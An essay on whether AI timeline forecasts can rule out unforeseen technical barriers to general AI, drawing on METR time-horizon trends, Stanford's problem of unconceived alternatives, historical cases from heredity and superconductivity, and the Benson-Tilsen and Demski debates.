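# Can forecasters rule out unforeseen barriers on the current path to general AI?

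## What a timeline forecast claims and what counts as a barrier

General AI means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. A timeline forecast gives a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. Most forecasters extend a measured trend into the future and then check the result against the obstacles they know of. They cannot check for obstacles that nobody has thought of, or for unforeseen advances that would bring the date forward.

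People often quote a forecast as a single year, which leaves out most of the forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within about two years, and many readers took the title for a prediction. The authors later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians (the dates by which they gave a 50% chance) were somewhat later. The medians are later because the date could fall decades after the most likely year but cannot be earlier than today, which gives the distribution a long tail on the late side. That tail should include the probability of a barrier ahead.

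What a forecast claims also depends heavily on the level of capability the forecaster picks. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts two fairly early milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers with no AI. As late as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave that second milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work down.

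Surveys of AI researchers cover much larger targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, discusses a large 2023 survey in which the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey the year before. The wording of the question alone can shift an answer by ten to fifteen years.

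Each of these targets stands in for general AI, and the choice of target determines which barriers matter. If present methods can automate programming but cannot learn to run a company, a forecast of the Automated Coder would come true on schedule, but a forecast of full automation would fail badly.

### The current path

The current path is the recipe that the leading laboratories now follow. They build large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training rather than on rules a person wrote. Developers train each new generation with more computing power and more data, including text, code, images and, increasingly, material that models produce. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The finished model can reason at length by writing out intermediate steps before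 it answers, using more computation on harder questions. Developers then use the models as agents, with software that gives them tools and lets them work through long tasks step by step.

The inputs to this recipe have grown steadily. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the growth into three yearly factors. Better hardware multiplies computation per dollar by about 1.5, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". The report says this growth could continue without major blockers until at least the end of the decade, but that progress under the present paradigm may equally run into its natural limits by then.

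### The trend in late 2026

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project rely heavily on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, despite its flaws.

The measure begins with people. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, p, against the human time, t:

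p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours (it usually finishes several times faster than a person) or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. METR writes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

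METR estimated that the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and every 131 days from 2023 (107 to 161), figures that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses to model AI research. By spring 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At these three rates, the horizon grows by factors of roughly 3.6, 7 and 10 a year.

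METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge that they do not know what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

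The most striking result so far comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's model, according to a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. The problem had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, but it was evidently no barrier. A machine can also check its answer, which matters for what follows.

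### What counts as a barrier

A barrier is something that keeps the current path from reaching general AI for years, even with more of the same inputs. On a chart, it would look like a rising line that goes flat. Other things can produce a similar pattern, so a forecaster has to distinguish them from barriers to estimate how likely barriers are.

A slowdown delays general AI but leaves it achievable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in the first year of their scenario had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At the lower pace, the scenario's final run from automated coding to superintelligence would move from 2027 to somewhere between late 2027 and mid-2029, a delay of months or a year or two.

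A shortage of inputs ends when somebody supplies more. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly than before, which would delay progress without showing that the method has a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues mention a possible shortage of high-quality training data, which they think models may overcome by learning from their own interactions. The compute bottleneck in Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, is closer to a barrier. AI now does a growing share of AI research, but researchers need hardware to test ideas, so extra research labour may stop helping once experiments use up all the chips. A laboratory in that position would seem to have hit a barrier, but more chips would let it make progress again.

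Governments or companies may also decide to stop. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise lists a choice to stop separately from a bottleneck that laboratories run into. If a forecast turns out wrong because of a treaty, that doesn't make it wrong on the technical question.

Even among true barriers, forecasters know far more about some than about others. They can both describe and estimate the size of a few candidates. For example, work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the difference. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon inferred from the models' benchmark scores is 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. If the gap stays at 33, it amounts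 to a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each, provided that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, which METR has found to be about right. The gap would become a barrier only if it widened as fast as the benchmark horizon grew, so that performance on real work stopped improving. Naam's data fall between these two cases, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew from June to October 2026, but much more slowly than the extrapolations had implied.

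Judgement is a possible barrier whose size nobody has estimated. Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, as in code and formal mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a research direction. Nobody knows how far skill at checkable work carries over to work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a doubling time can't be calculated from one step on a verbal scale, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts name other obstacles of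 this kind, and most of those haven't been measured either.

Both of these count as foreseen barriers because somebody has described them, even if no forecaster gives them weight. An unforeseen barrier is one that nobody has described at the time of the forecast. Nobody can give a current example without describing the barrier, so examples have to come from the past. In these cases, a field stalled, somebody worked out why, and the forecasts made before the stall had not mentioned the cause.

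### Three meanings of "rule out"

Ruling something out can mean proving it impossible. Nobody has proved that the current path is free of barriers, and it is hard to see what such a proof would look like, since no theory lets us predict which abilities a network will lack given its size and training.

More often, ruling something out means giving it a negligible probability. Davidson writes that recent evidence "rules out" the strongest bottleneck views, arguing that extra labour has already sped up Anthropic's research about twofold, which would be impossible if those views were right. Davidson adds that bottlenecks could still take effect later. How small a probability must be to count as negligible depends on how the forecast will be used. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies they consider unlikely, because the consequences would be so large. A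 5% chance of a decade's delay may be negligible to someone drafting emergency plans for next year but matter a great deal to someone borrowing money to build data centres.

Finally, a forecaster can rule something out by leaving it out of the model, sometimes without noticing. METR fits an exponential to its horizon data and explains why it does not fit a logistic curve, the S-shape that rises and then levels off at a ceiling. It has seen no sign of slowing, and the early part of a logistic looks like an exponential. The algebra bears this out. A logistic with ceiling L, growth rate k and midpoint s is

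L / (1 + e^(−k(t − s)))

and well before the midpoint this is almost exactly L·e^(−ks)·e^(kt). Early data therefore fix k and the product L·e^(−ks), but not L itself. A ceiling at tasks of one working year and a ceiling at tasks of a century would look nearly the same in data that stop at a week. METR's choice is reasonable as a description of the past. Anyone who extends the fitted line into the future has assumed that there is no ceiling within the range of the forecast, and the data did not show that.

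A simple mixture shows how the last two meanings are connected. Let M(t) be the probability that a trend model gives for general AI by date t. Let b be the chance of an unforeseen barrier and L(t) the probability of arrival by t if there is one. Let a be the chance of an unforeseen advance and E(t) the matching probability. Then

P(t) = (1 − a − b)·M(t) + b·L(t) + a·E(t)

With the invented values M = 60%, L = 5% and E = 90%, setting b to 10% and a to zero lowers the forecast from 60% to 54.5%. Raising a to 10% as well brings the forecast to 57.5%. A forecaster who reports M alone has set both a and b to zero, and may never have considered either. So the question about unforeseen barriers is mostly whether a small b is defensible, and whether forecasters who left b out had grounds for doing so.

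Human brains do general cognitive work on about twenty watts. If machines can reproduce the mechanisms behind human abilities, then it is physically possible to build general intelligence, and no barrier can block every method of building it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends scepticism about very fast timelines but still holds that a responsible sceptic should not assume that human abilities rest on mechanisms no machine could reproduce. The existence of brains doesn't show whether large neural networks, scaled up and trained as they are today, will reach general intelligence, or how long finding another method would take if they don't. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but inventors who strapped flapping wings to their arms still fell. Brains also developed by a different route from today's models. Evolution produced them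 over hundreds of millions of years, and a child learns to reason from a few years in a body, with a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs.

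## The problem of unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science have long worried about possibilities that nobody has thought of. The best-known modern argument is Kyle Stanford's, made in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) and the book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Stanford argues against scientific realism, roughly the view that our best theories are approximately true even where they describe things nobody can observe. He objects that scientists have probably overlooked rival theories that the evidence supports just as well.

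The worry is old. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that for any hypothesis there are probably a thousand others that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The French physicist Pierre Duhem asked whether anyone would dare to insist that light must be either a swarm of particles or a wave. Physicists later replaced both pictures with quantum theory. Mill and Duhem raised only the possibility of unconceived alternatives, which a working scientist can reasonably set aside. But Kyle Stanford argues from history that such alternatives have repeatedly turned out to exist.

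### Stanford's argument

Scientists often come to believe a theory by elimination. They list the possible explanations of some evidence, find that all but one fail or do worse, and accept the one that remains. *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus, 2009) compares this to solving a murder in a secluded manor. If only five people could have done it and the evidence clears four of them, the fifth is guilty.

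The detective's reasoning works because the list of suspects is complete. If a scientist's list omits a serious rival, the surviving hypothesis may be only the best of a bad lot, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put it. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) describes how elimination shifts the problem to compiling the list, and how influential arguments of this kind have failed because of alternatives their proponents could not have foreseen.

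Stanford then turns to the historical record, where scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that were both scientifically serious and reasonably well confirmed by the evidence they already had. These two conditions exclude fantasies such as the idea that we live in a computer simulation. Stanford counts an alternative as serious if some scientific community later accepted it. Since a new theory usually has to explain what the old one explained, the old evidence generally supported the new theory too. Today's scientists are probably in the same position as their predecessors, so we should not believe theories that rest on eliminating alternatives in areas remote from everyday experience, such as the very small or the very distant past.

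The 2001 paper calls this predicament "recurrent, transient underdetermination". The evidence available at a given time does not settle which theory is right. Later evidence may settle it, but the same problem then arises for the next theory.

The pessimistic induction is an older argument that current theories will turn out to be false, as many successful past theories did. Realists can answer that current theories are far more precise and better tested than the discarded ones. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), Stanford points out that this answer doesn't help against the newer argument, which generalises about scientists rather than theories, because it is much harder to maintain that today's scientists are more imaginative than Newton or Darwin.

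### Heredity from Darwin to Weismann

Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed "pangenesis", the theory that each part of the body sheds minute granules, called gemmules, which circulate and gather in the reproductive organs. They then pass to the offspring, where they direct the growth of the corresponding parts. The theory explained many observations. On Darwin's account, children resemble their parents because they receive the parents' gemmules, and a lost limb can regrow because gemmules collect at the wound. An ancestral trait can reappear because gemmules can lie dormant, even for thousands of generations, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project.

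On this theory, the parent's body causes the child's body through gemmules. Darwin missed the possibility that the two share a common cause. In modern genetics, for example, parent and child are alike because both grew from the same hereditary material, which the parent's body merely carries.

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton came close to it. Galton transfused blood between rabbits to see whether it carried gemmules, and found no effect on the offspring. By 1875 he had a different theory, in which a fertilised egg contains a stock of hereditary elements, a few of which develop into the body while the rest stay latent and pass to the next generation. Darwin read Galton's essay in proof. In his reply of 7 November 1875, *To Francis Galton*, he admitted that he could not "fully grasp" the points on which they differed. He also could not work out where, on Galton's account, a male animal got the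 innumerable gemmules in its sperm, a natural question for someone who assumes that the body has to make them.

Stanford takes Darwin's difficulty in understanding Galton as a sign that scientists can fail to recognise a serious rival theory even when presented with one. Darwin's letter is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because he partly blamed Galton's undefined terms, and a younger associate later said that Darwin had seen continuous hereditary material as a logical possibility and hoped to rule it out by experiment.

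August Weismann's mistake supports Stanford better, because Weismann filled the gap that Darwin left but then overlooked an alternative himself. In Weismann's theory, which Zou summarises in *The Germ-Plasm*, a substance in the germ cells carries the hereditary information. To explain how a single egg gives rise to both skin and nerve, Weismann concluded that this germ-plasm breaks up into its components as the embryo develops, so that different cells end up with different parts of it. According to Stanford, Weismann believed this only because he thought of no other mechanism. In fact, nearly every cell keeps the full set of genes and uses only some of them.

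### Objections and Stanford's replies

Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, re-examine the same history and find that other biologists did not share Darwin's confidence. Darwin published pangenesis as a "provisional hypothesis" but was privately sure of it. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it grouped many facts together, but complained that every element of it was an inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed four unknown properties that gemmules would need. If biologists in general withheld belief, the case shows only that one scientist was overconfident. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, likewise argues that failures by individual scientists do not show that science as a whole has failed.

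Novick and Scholl argue that biologists wanted stronger grounds for a theory than the elimination of its rivals. Before using a cause in an explanation, researchers had to show independently that it existed and could produce the effect. By 1916 Calvin Bridges, working on fruit flies with Thomas Hunt Morgan, could show both for chromosomes. Occasionally a female's two X chromosomes fail to separate, leaving some eggs with both and others with none. Bridges saw the abnormal chromosomes under the microscope, and the offspring's traits matched them exactly. Eggs that had lost only the X had also lost the mother's sex-linked traits. Biologists could therefore conclude that chromosomes carry hereditary factors without surveying every rival theory of heredity.

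This kind of evidence reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the 1940s Oswald Avery's group found that purified DNA could transfer a heritable trait between bacteria, and its members later cut the protein contamination to 0.02%. Sceptics still asked whether the remaining protein was responsible, but by then the remaining alternatives were specific enough to test. Novick and Scholl concede that it is riskier to claim that a known cause also produces a further range of effects, because an unknown cause may produce them instead.

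Magnus limits the argument by treating it as a case-by-case warning. It applies only where scientists rely on elimination and have no good reason to think their list of alternatives is complete, and nobody can tell in advance how many theories that covers. Magnus also doubts that being a "serious" alternative is a timeless property of a theory. Special relativity was compatible with every observation physicists had made by 1785, but they would have had no reason then to prefer it to ordinary mechanics. Stanford is sometimes equally cautious and sometimes claims much more, but he exempts what he calls projective inference, in which scientists take a cause they know to operate in some cases and extend it to others of the same kind.

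Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, grants that scientists miss alternatives but denies that this matters much. Physicists changed their theories of the electron several times, but they kept the belief that it has negative charge because they could use that property to move electrons in predictable ways. Stanford worries that we learn only in hindsight which parts of a theory will survive. Chakravartty answers that we can identify those parts in advance, because they describe the properties we use to manipulate things. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report the philosopher Juha Saatsi's objection that Stanford's argument only recombines older anti-realist ones. Magnus disagrees, arguing that scientists' failure to exhaust the possibilities would explain why so many successful theories proved false, which the older argument left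 unexplained.

The most important objection for forecasting is that scientists now search harder for alternatives. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that a large community with good communication and the right incentives may cover the possibilities even if no individual can. Dellsén similarly argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance that a theory has an unseen rival depends on how scientists organise themselves and how long the theory has stood.

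Stanford replies that the organisation of science has made it more conservative. Until the mid-nineteenth century many scientists were amateurs of independent means who could pursue whatever they liked, whereas professionals depend on the good opinion of their colleagues. After the Second World War, governments began to fund projects by peer review, so researchers have to persuade a panel steeped in current theory before they start. On large projects, younger scientists work on their seniors' ideas. The median age at which researchers with PhDs first won a main grant from the US National Institutes of Health rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003.

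These figures show who gets the money, which is only indirect evidence of how many ideas go unexplored. Stanford cites a more direct experiment, in which reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional treatments above fictitious studies of unorthodox ones, though the evidence in both was equally strong. Stanford admits that these pressures are hard to weigh against the advantages of size and diversity. Still, the evidence makes it unsafe to assume that a bigger community has a more complete list of alternatives.

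### The same argument about barriers

A forecast can rest on elimination too. Someone who is confident about general AI may go through the known obstacles, such as shortage of data or unreliability on long tasks, and observe that each one is falling. Adapted to forecasts, Stanford's argument would run like this:

1. Forecasters' confidence in the current path rests on showing that every known obstacle is giving way.
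2. This gives good grounds for confidence only if the list contains every serious obstacle.
3. In the past, such lists have repeatedly left out the obstacle that mattered.
4. Therefore today's list probably leaves one out as well.

Forecasters would object that they do not rely on eliminating obstacles. They extend a measured trend, which looks like the projective inference that Stanford exempts. This is a fair defence of short-range forecasts, because developers vary the inputs, see performance change, and so have something like Bridges's evidence that computing power and reinforcement learning can produce the improvement. But they have that evidence only for the kinds of task they can measure, mostly software work lasting up to about a week. To extend the trend to everything people do over whole careers, a forecaster must assume that nothing new will interfere, usually because no one can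 name anything that would. A forecast of general AI therefore depends on elimination much more heavily than a forecast of next year's time horizon does. The warning about unconceived alternatives has to be applied to forecasts case by case, as Magnus says it should be to theories.

The demand for a complete list is too strict for forecasts. A theory is false if a true rival to it is missing from the list, but when forecasters miss an obstacle, engineers will usually spend some weeks or months on it and carry on. A forecaster's list is good enough if it includes every obstacle that could hold up the current path for years, even if it omits many others.

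The heredity cases can't support the claim about barriers, because Darwin and Weismann overlooked theories and neither was predicting when a technology would arrive. To test the claim, we would need examples of fields where people had listed the obstacles and progress then stopped for some other reason, along with a count of similar fields where progress continued. Fusion power and earlier approaches to AI provide some examples of stalled progress, but those alone can't show how often progress stalls.

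*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* criticises Stanford along similar lines. It denies that history gives evidence of overlooked rivals in particular domains, and holds that the real challenge for realists is to give evidence that such rivals are unlikely. Similarly, nobody has shown that an unforeseen barrier is probable on the current path to general AI, but a forecaster who assigns it zero probability still needs to give a reason.

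Even a nearly certain gap in the list can leave the chance of a barrier fairly small. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the list omits some real obstacle, a 30% chance that the worst omission is serious enough to stop progress, and a 40% chance that, if so, nobody finds a way round it for years. The chance of an unforeseen barrier is then

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 11%

These numbers are invented. The "probably" in the conclusion applies to the first, but a timeline forecast depends on their product. Stanford's argument is a good reason to set that product above zero, but it helps very little in choosing its size.

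### One working route is enough

Unlike a theory, which has to be true, a technology only has to work. Farmers bred better cattle and wheat for thousands of years without a correct theory of heredity, and Darwin's mistaken theory did not stop them. AI developers similarly improve their systems without a theory that predicts which abilities a network will acquire.

Developers can also try several routes. Suppose there are four ways to extend the current path, each with a 50% chance of being blocked. If the four are independent, the chance that all fail is 1/16, or about 6%. But the routes share much, including the type of network, the chips and the dependence on scoring a model's work. If there is also a 10% chance of a shared flaw that blocks all four, the total rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/16, or about 16%. An unforeseen barrier would most likely come from something the routes have in common,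 because developers can respond to a problem with one route by switching to another.

AI developers can also retry after a failure. A false theory may satisfy everyone for decades, which removes the motive to look for a better one, whereas a laboratory whose models stop improving knows that something is wrong and has a strong reason to fix it. But retrying takes time, so an obstacle can make a timeline forecast wrong even if developers eventually overcome it. If they have a 30% chance each year of getting past an obstacle, they have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of still being stuck after five years.

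Stanford's point about conservatism is relevant to how many independent routes to general AI there are. He cites the philosopher Kevin Zollman's work on idealised scientific communities, in which freer communication brings faster agreement but a greater risk of settling too early on an inferior view. The leading AI laboratories quickly copy one another's methods and put most of their money into the same approach. If that approach fails, they may have few developed alternatives.

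The same conservatism probably makes the list of known obstacles to general AI more complete than the list of known routes to it. Anyone can propose a barrier, and critics of AI have proposed many. But a researcher who wants to test a new way of building AI at scale needs scarce chips and a sponsor willing to risk them. A good idea may therefore sit untested for years, and its eventual success would surprise nearly all forecasters.

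### Superconductivity and unconceived routes

Unforeseen advances happen. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered that mercury loses all electrical resistance when cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero (4 K). By 1973 the best known superconductor, a compound of niobium and germanium, superconducted at up to about 23 K. That record stood for 13 years, seemingly for good reason. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer had explained in 1957 how vibrations in a crystal bind electrons into pairs that flow without resistance, and many physicists concluded that this mechanism could not produce superconductivity above about 30 K.

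Between 1911 and 1973, the highest known temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.3 K a year. At that rate, it would have passed 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen, around 2150. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM found signs of superconductivity at 30 K or slightly above in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper, a ceramic that few people would have thought worth trying. Early the next year, other researchers reached about 93 K with a related compound, so cheap liquid nitrogen could replace liquid helium as the coolant.

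Physicists had also arrived at the ceiling by elimination. They had established only one mechanism, crystal vibrations, and took its apparent limit for a limit on superconductivity itself. They also set the limit of that mechanism too low. In 2001 researchers found that magnesium diboride, which relies on crystal vibrations, superconducts at 39 K. In 2015 a hydrogen compound under more than a million atmospheres superconducted at about 200 K, apparently by the same mechanism.

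Sceptics about AI often argue in a similar way that neural networks can't acquire some ability because every known method of teaching it fails. If there are methods not yet known, this conclusion is as insecure as an optimist's claim that there are no barriers.

The ceramics also ran into trouble that few enthusiasts had expected in 1987. The boundaries between the crystal grains restricted the current, and manufacturers took many years to make long wires that carried enough. The temperature record rose far sooner than anyone had forecast, but the lossless power lines that newspapers had promised did not follow. Superconductivity is famous because it was such a surprise, so we can't use it to estimate how often such surprises occur.

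Someone who raises the chance of an unforeseen barrier, *b*, because people overlook things should therefore also consider raising the chance of an unforeseen advance, *a*. The two can change the forecast by different amounts. In the earlier mixture, a barrier changes it by b(L − M) and an advance by a(E − M), where M, L and E are the chances of general AI by some date on the trend model, with a barrier and with an advance. With the values used there, including an M of 60%, a 10% chance of a barrier lowered the forecast by 5.5 percentage points and a 10% chance of an advance raised it by 3. For an earlier date, M might be 20%, L 2% and E 60%. The same 10% chances would then lower the forecast by only 1.8 points and raise it by 4. A barrier matters most to a forecaster who already thinks general AI will probably have arrived by the date in question, and an advance matters most to one who thinks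 it probably won't have.

### Popper on predicting knowledge

Karl Popper thought the problem was more fundamental than an incomplete list of alternatives. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, that no scientific method can predict that growth, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. If a scientist could work out today the content of a theory that people will first discover next year, the scientist would already have the theory, so its first discovery could not happen next year. Popper extended the point to machines, holding that no predictor can foresee its own future results by scientific methods.

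Popper's argument applies only to the content of future knowledge, so it doesn't rule out every forecast of when general AI will arrive, even if general AI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. A person can predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which. Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, including economic predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. AI's time horizon has lengthened steadily since 2019 while developers changed their methods several times, most visibly by training models to reason at length before answering. Someone who had extended the early data would have predicted the later figures roughly correctly without inventing any of those methods. Similarly, forecasters can estimate how often fields run into unforeseen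 barriers without being able to describe the next one.

Predictions of this sort can still be badly wrong about dates, which are what a timeline forecast predicts. In a lecture around 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert ranked three open problems by how soon he expected them to be solved. He hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and thought the youngest people in the audience might live to see one of Fermat's last theorem. He said nobody in the hall would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The problems were solved in exactly the reverse order. The transcendence proof came about ten years later, Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November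 2026.

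## Is failing to see a blocker evidence that there is none?

Many people who expect general AI soon say they have looked for an obstacle and found none. Stanford's history of overlooked theories suggests that this is not very reassuring. But a search that finds nothing can still be good evidence. A driver has reason to trust a car's brakes if a mechanic has inspected them and found no fault, and more reason if the mechanic took the wheels off first.

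### Bridges and cattle

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen criticised what he called the "no blockers" intuition, the idea that researchers have solved the problems that once stood between existing AI systems and general AI, so general AI could arrive at any time. He argued that a design doesn't work merely because nobody can see a problem with it. Bridges stand because engineers have worked out how to carry the load. Most ways of arranging steel hold nothing up, so a heap of steel isn't a bridge just because someone sees no reason for it to collapse. Similarly, most computer programs do not keep getting more capable.

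A similar belief is that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or AI that does AI research. Researchers may have a useful version of X for years without having the version that general AI needs. Benson-Tilsen's example is self-play, in which a system improves by competing against itself. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way, but that doesn't show that researchers already have the method by which evolution produced human intelligence, because children at play and animals competing to survive face a far richer set of challenges than a program playing a board game against its own copy.

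Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objected that some things do succeed unless something stops them. Farmers bred better cattle by choosing which animals to breed, without understanding how their bodies work. If AI systems grow in a similar way, the absence of a blocker is a good reason to expect success.

Benson-Tilsen accepted the point about cattle but denied that it applies to AI. Breeders choose among animals that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have made to work, whereas AI developers begin with a network of random numbers. The comparison would hold if developers were varying and selecting digital copies of human brains.

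The cattle comparison fits current AI better than this answer allows. Developers begin with random numbers, but they train the network on an enormous amount of text by people who could already reason. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with the researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen replies that text records the results of thinking and very little of the process. Mathematicians rarely write down the ideas they tried and dropped. Demski thinks reinforcement learning can supply much of what is missing, because it strengthens whatever reasoning led to a right answer, including reasoning that no one wrote down.

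Some people base the "no blockers" intuition on the argument that so many researchers are trying to build general AI that one of them will succeed unless a very strong obstacle stops them all. Benson-Tilsen largely agrees, but points out that this doesn't show whether the necessary ideas already exist. It would be circular to argue that no new ideas are needed because, if they were, somebody would have them.

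### Whack-a-mole

In an earlier live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, an audience member, Mateusz, argued that forecasters should expect obstacles nobody has named. He adapted the argument from ones about AI catastrophe. People who fear a catastrophe describe a danger, an optimist suggests a remedy, they describe another danger, and so on. They say the optimist should eventually conclude that there will be a danger nobody has thought of, and that patching dangers one at a time will fail. Mateusz noticed the same pattern when Benson-Tilsen described a shortcoming of language models and Demski suggested a way around it. By this reasoning, Demski should expect shortcomings nobody has described, and would need a general understanding of intelligence to confidently forecast powerful AI within a few years.

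Demski answered that the two cases differ in what happens after a mistake. If a superintelligent AI is dangerous in a way its makers missed, they may not get a second chance. A laboratory whose model lacks some ability can try again as often as it likes, so it can keep removing obstacles until none are left.

This is a strong reason to expect researchers to succeed eventually, but not by any particular date. When Demski considered the timing, he lowered his chance of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) before 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. By his count, the leading laboratories had made two large changes to their training methods by 2025: training on human ratings, which produced ChatGPT in November 2022, and training on problems with checkable answers, which produced the first reasoning models in September 2024. At one change every two years, they would make only one or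 two more before AI itself became a major help in research. He also expected that spending on computing power could not keep multiplying much beyond 2028 to 2030.

Retrying works best when a failure reveals what is missing. Benson-Tilsen points out that developers test ideas in small training runs and make few large ones, because large runs are expensive. They therefore find and fix the problems that appear in small runs, but they get few attempts at a problem that appears only in the largest systems, and each attempt is slow.

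Demski's other answer was that people need not fix every shortcoming themselves. AI may remain worse than people at many things and still become good enough at programming and research to take over the search for what it lacks. Demski gave the example of a professor whose design for an AI system takes generations of students thirty years to implement. If AI could write the code in weeks, researchers could try all the field's neglected ideas and learn much sooner which ones work.

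Benson-Tilsen doubts that the crucial ideas come faster when researchers have more time. Most scientists never have such an idea, and a lucky one has a single idea after a long struggle. He gives the example of a program that spends half its time on one step and a quarter on each of two others. Cutting the long step to almost nothing makes the program about twice as fast, but improving that step further barely helps. Similarly, if AI takes over everything in research except choosing what to investigate, that choice will limit how fast research can go.

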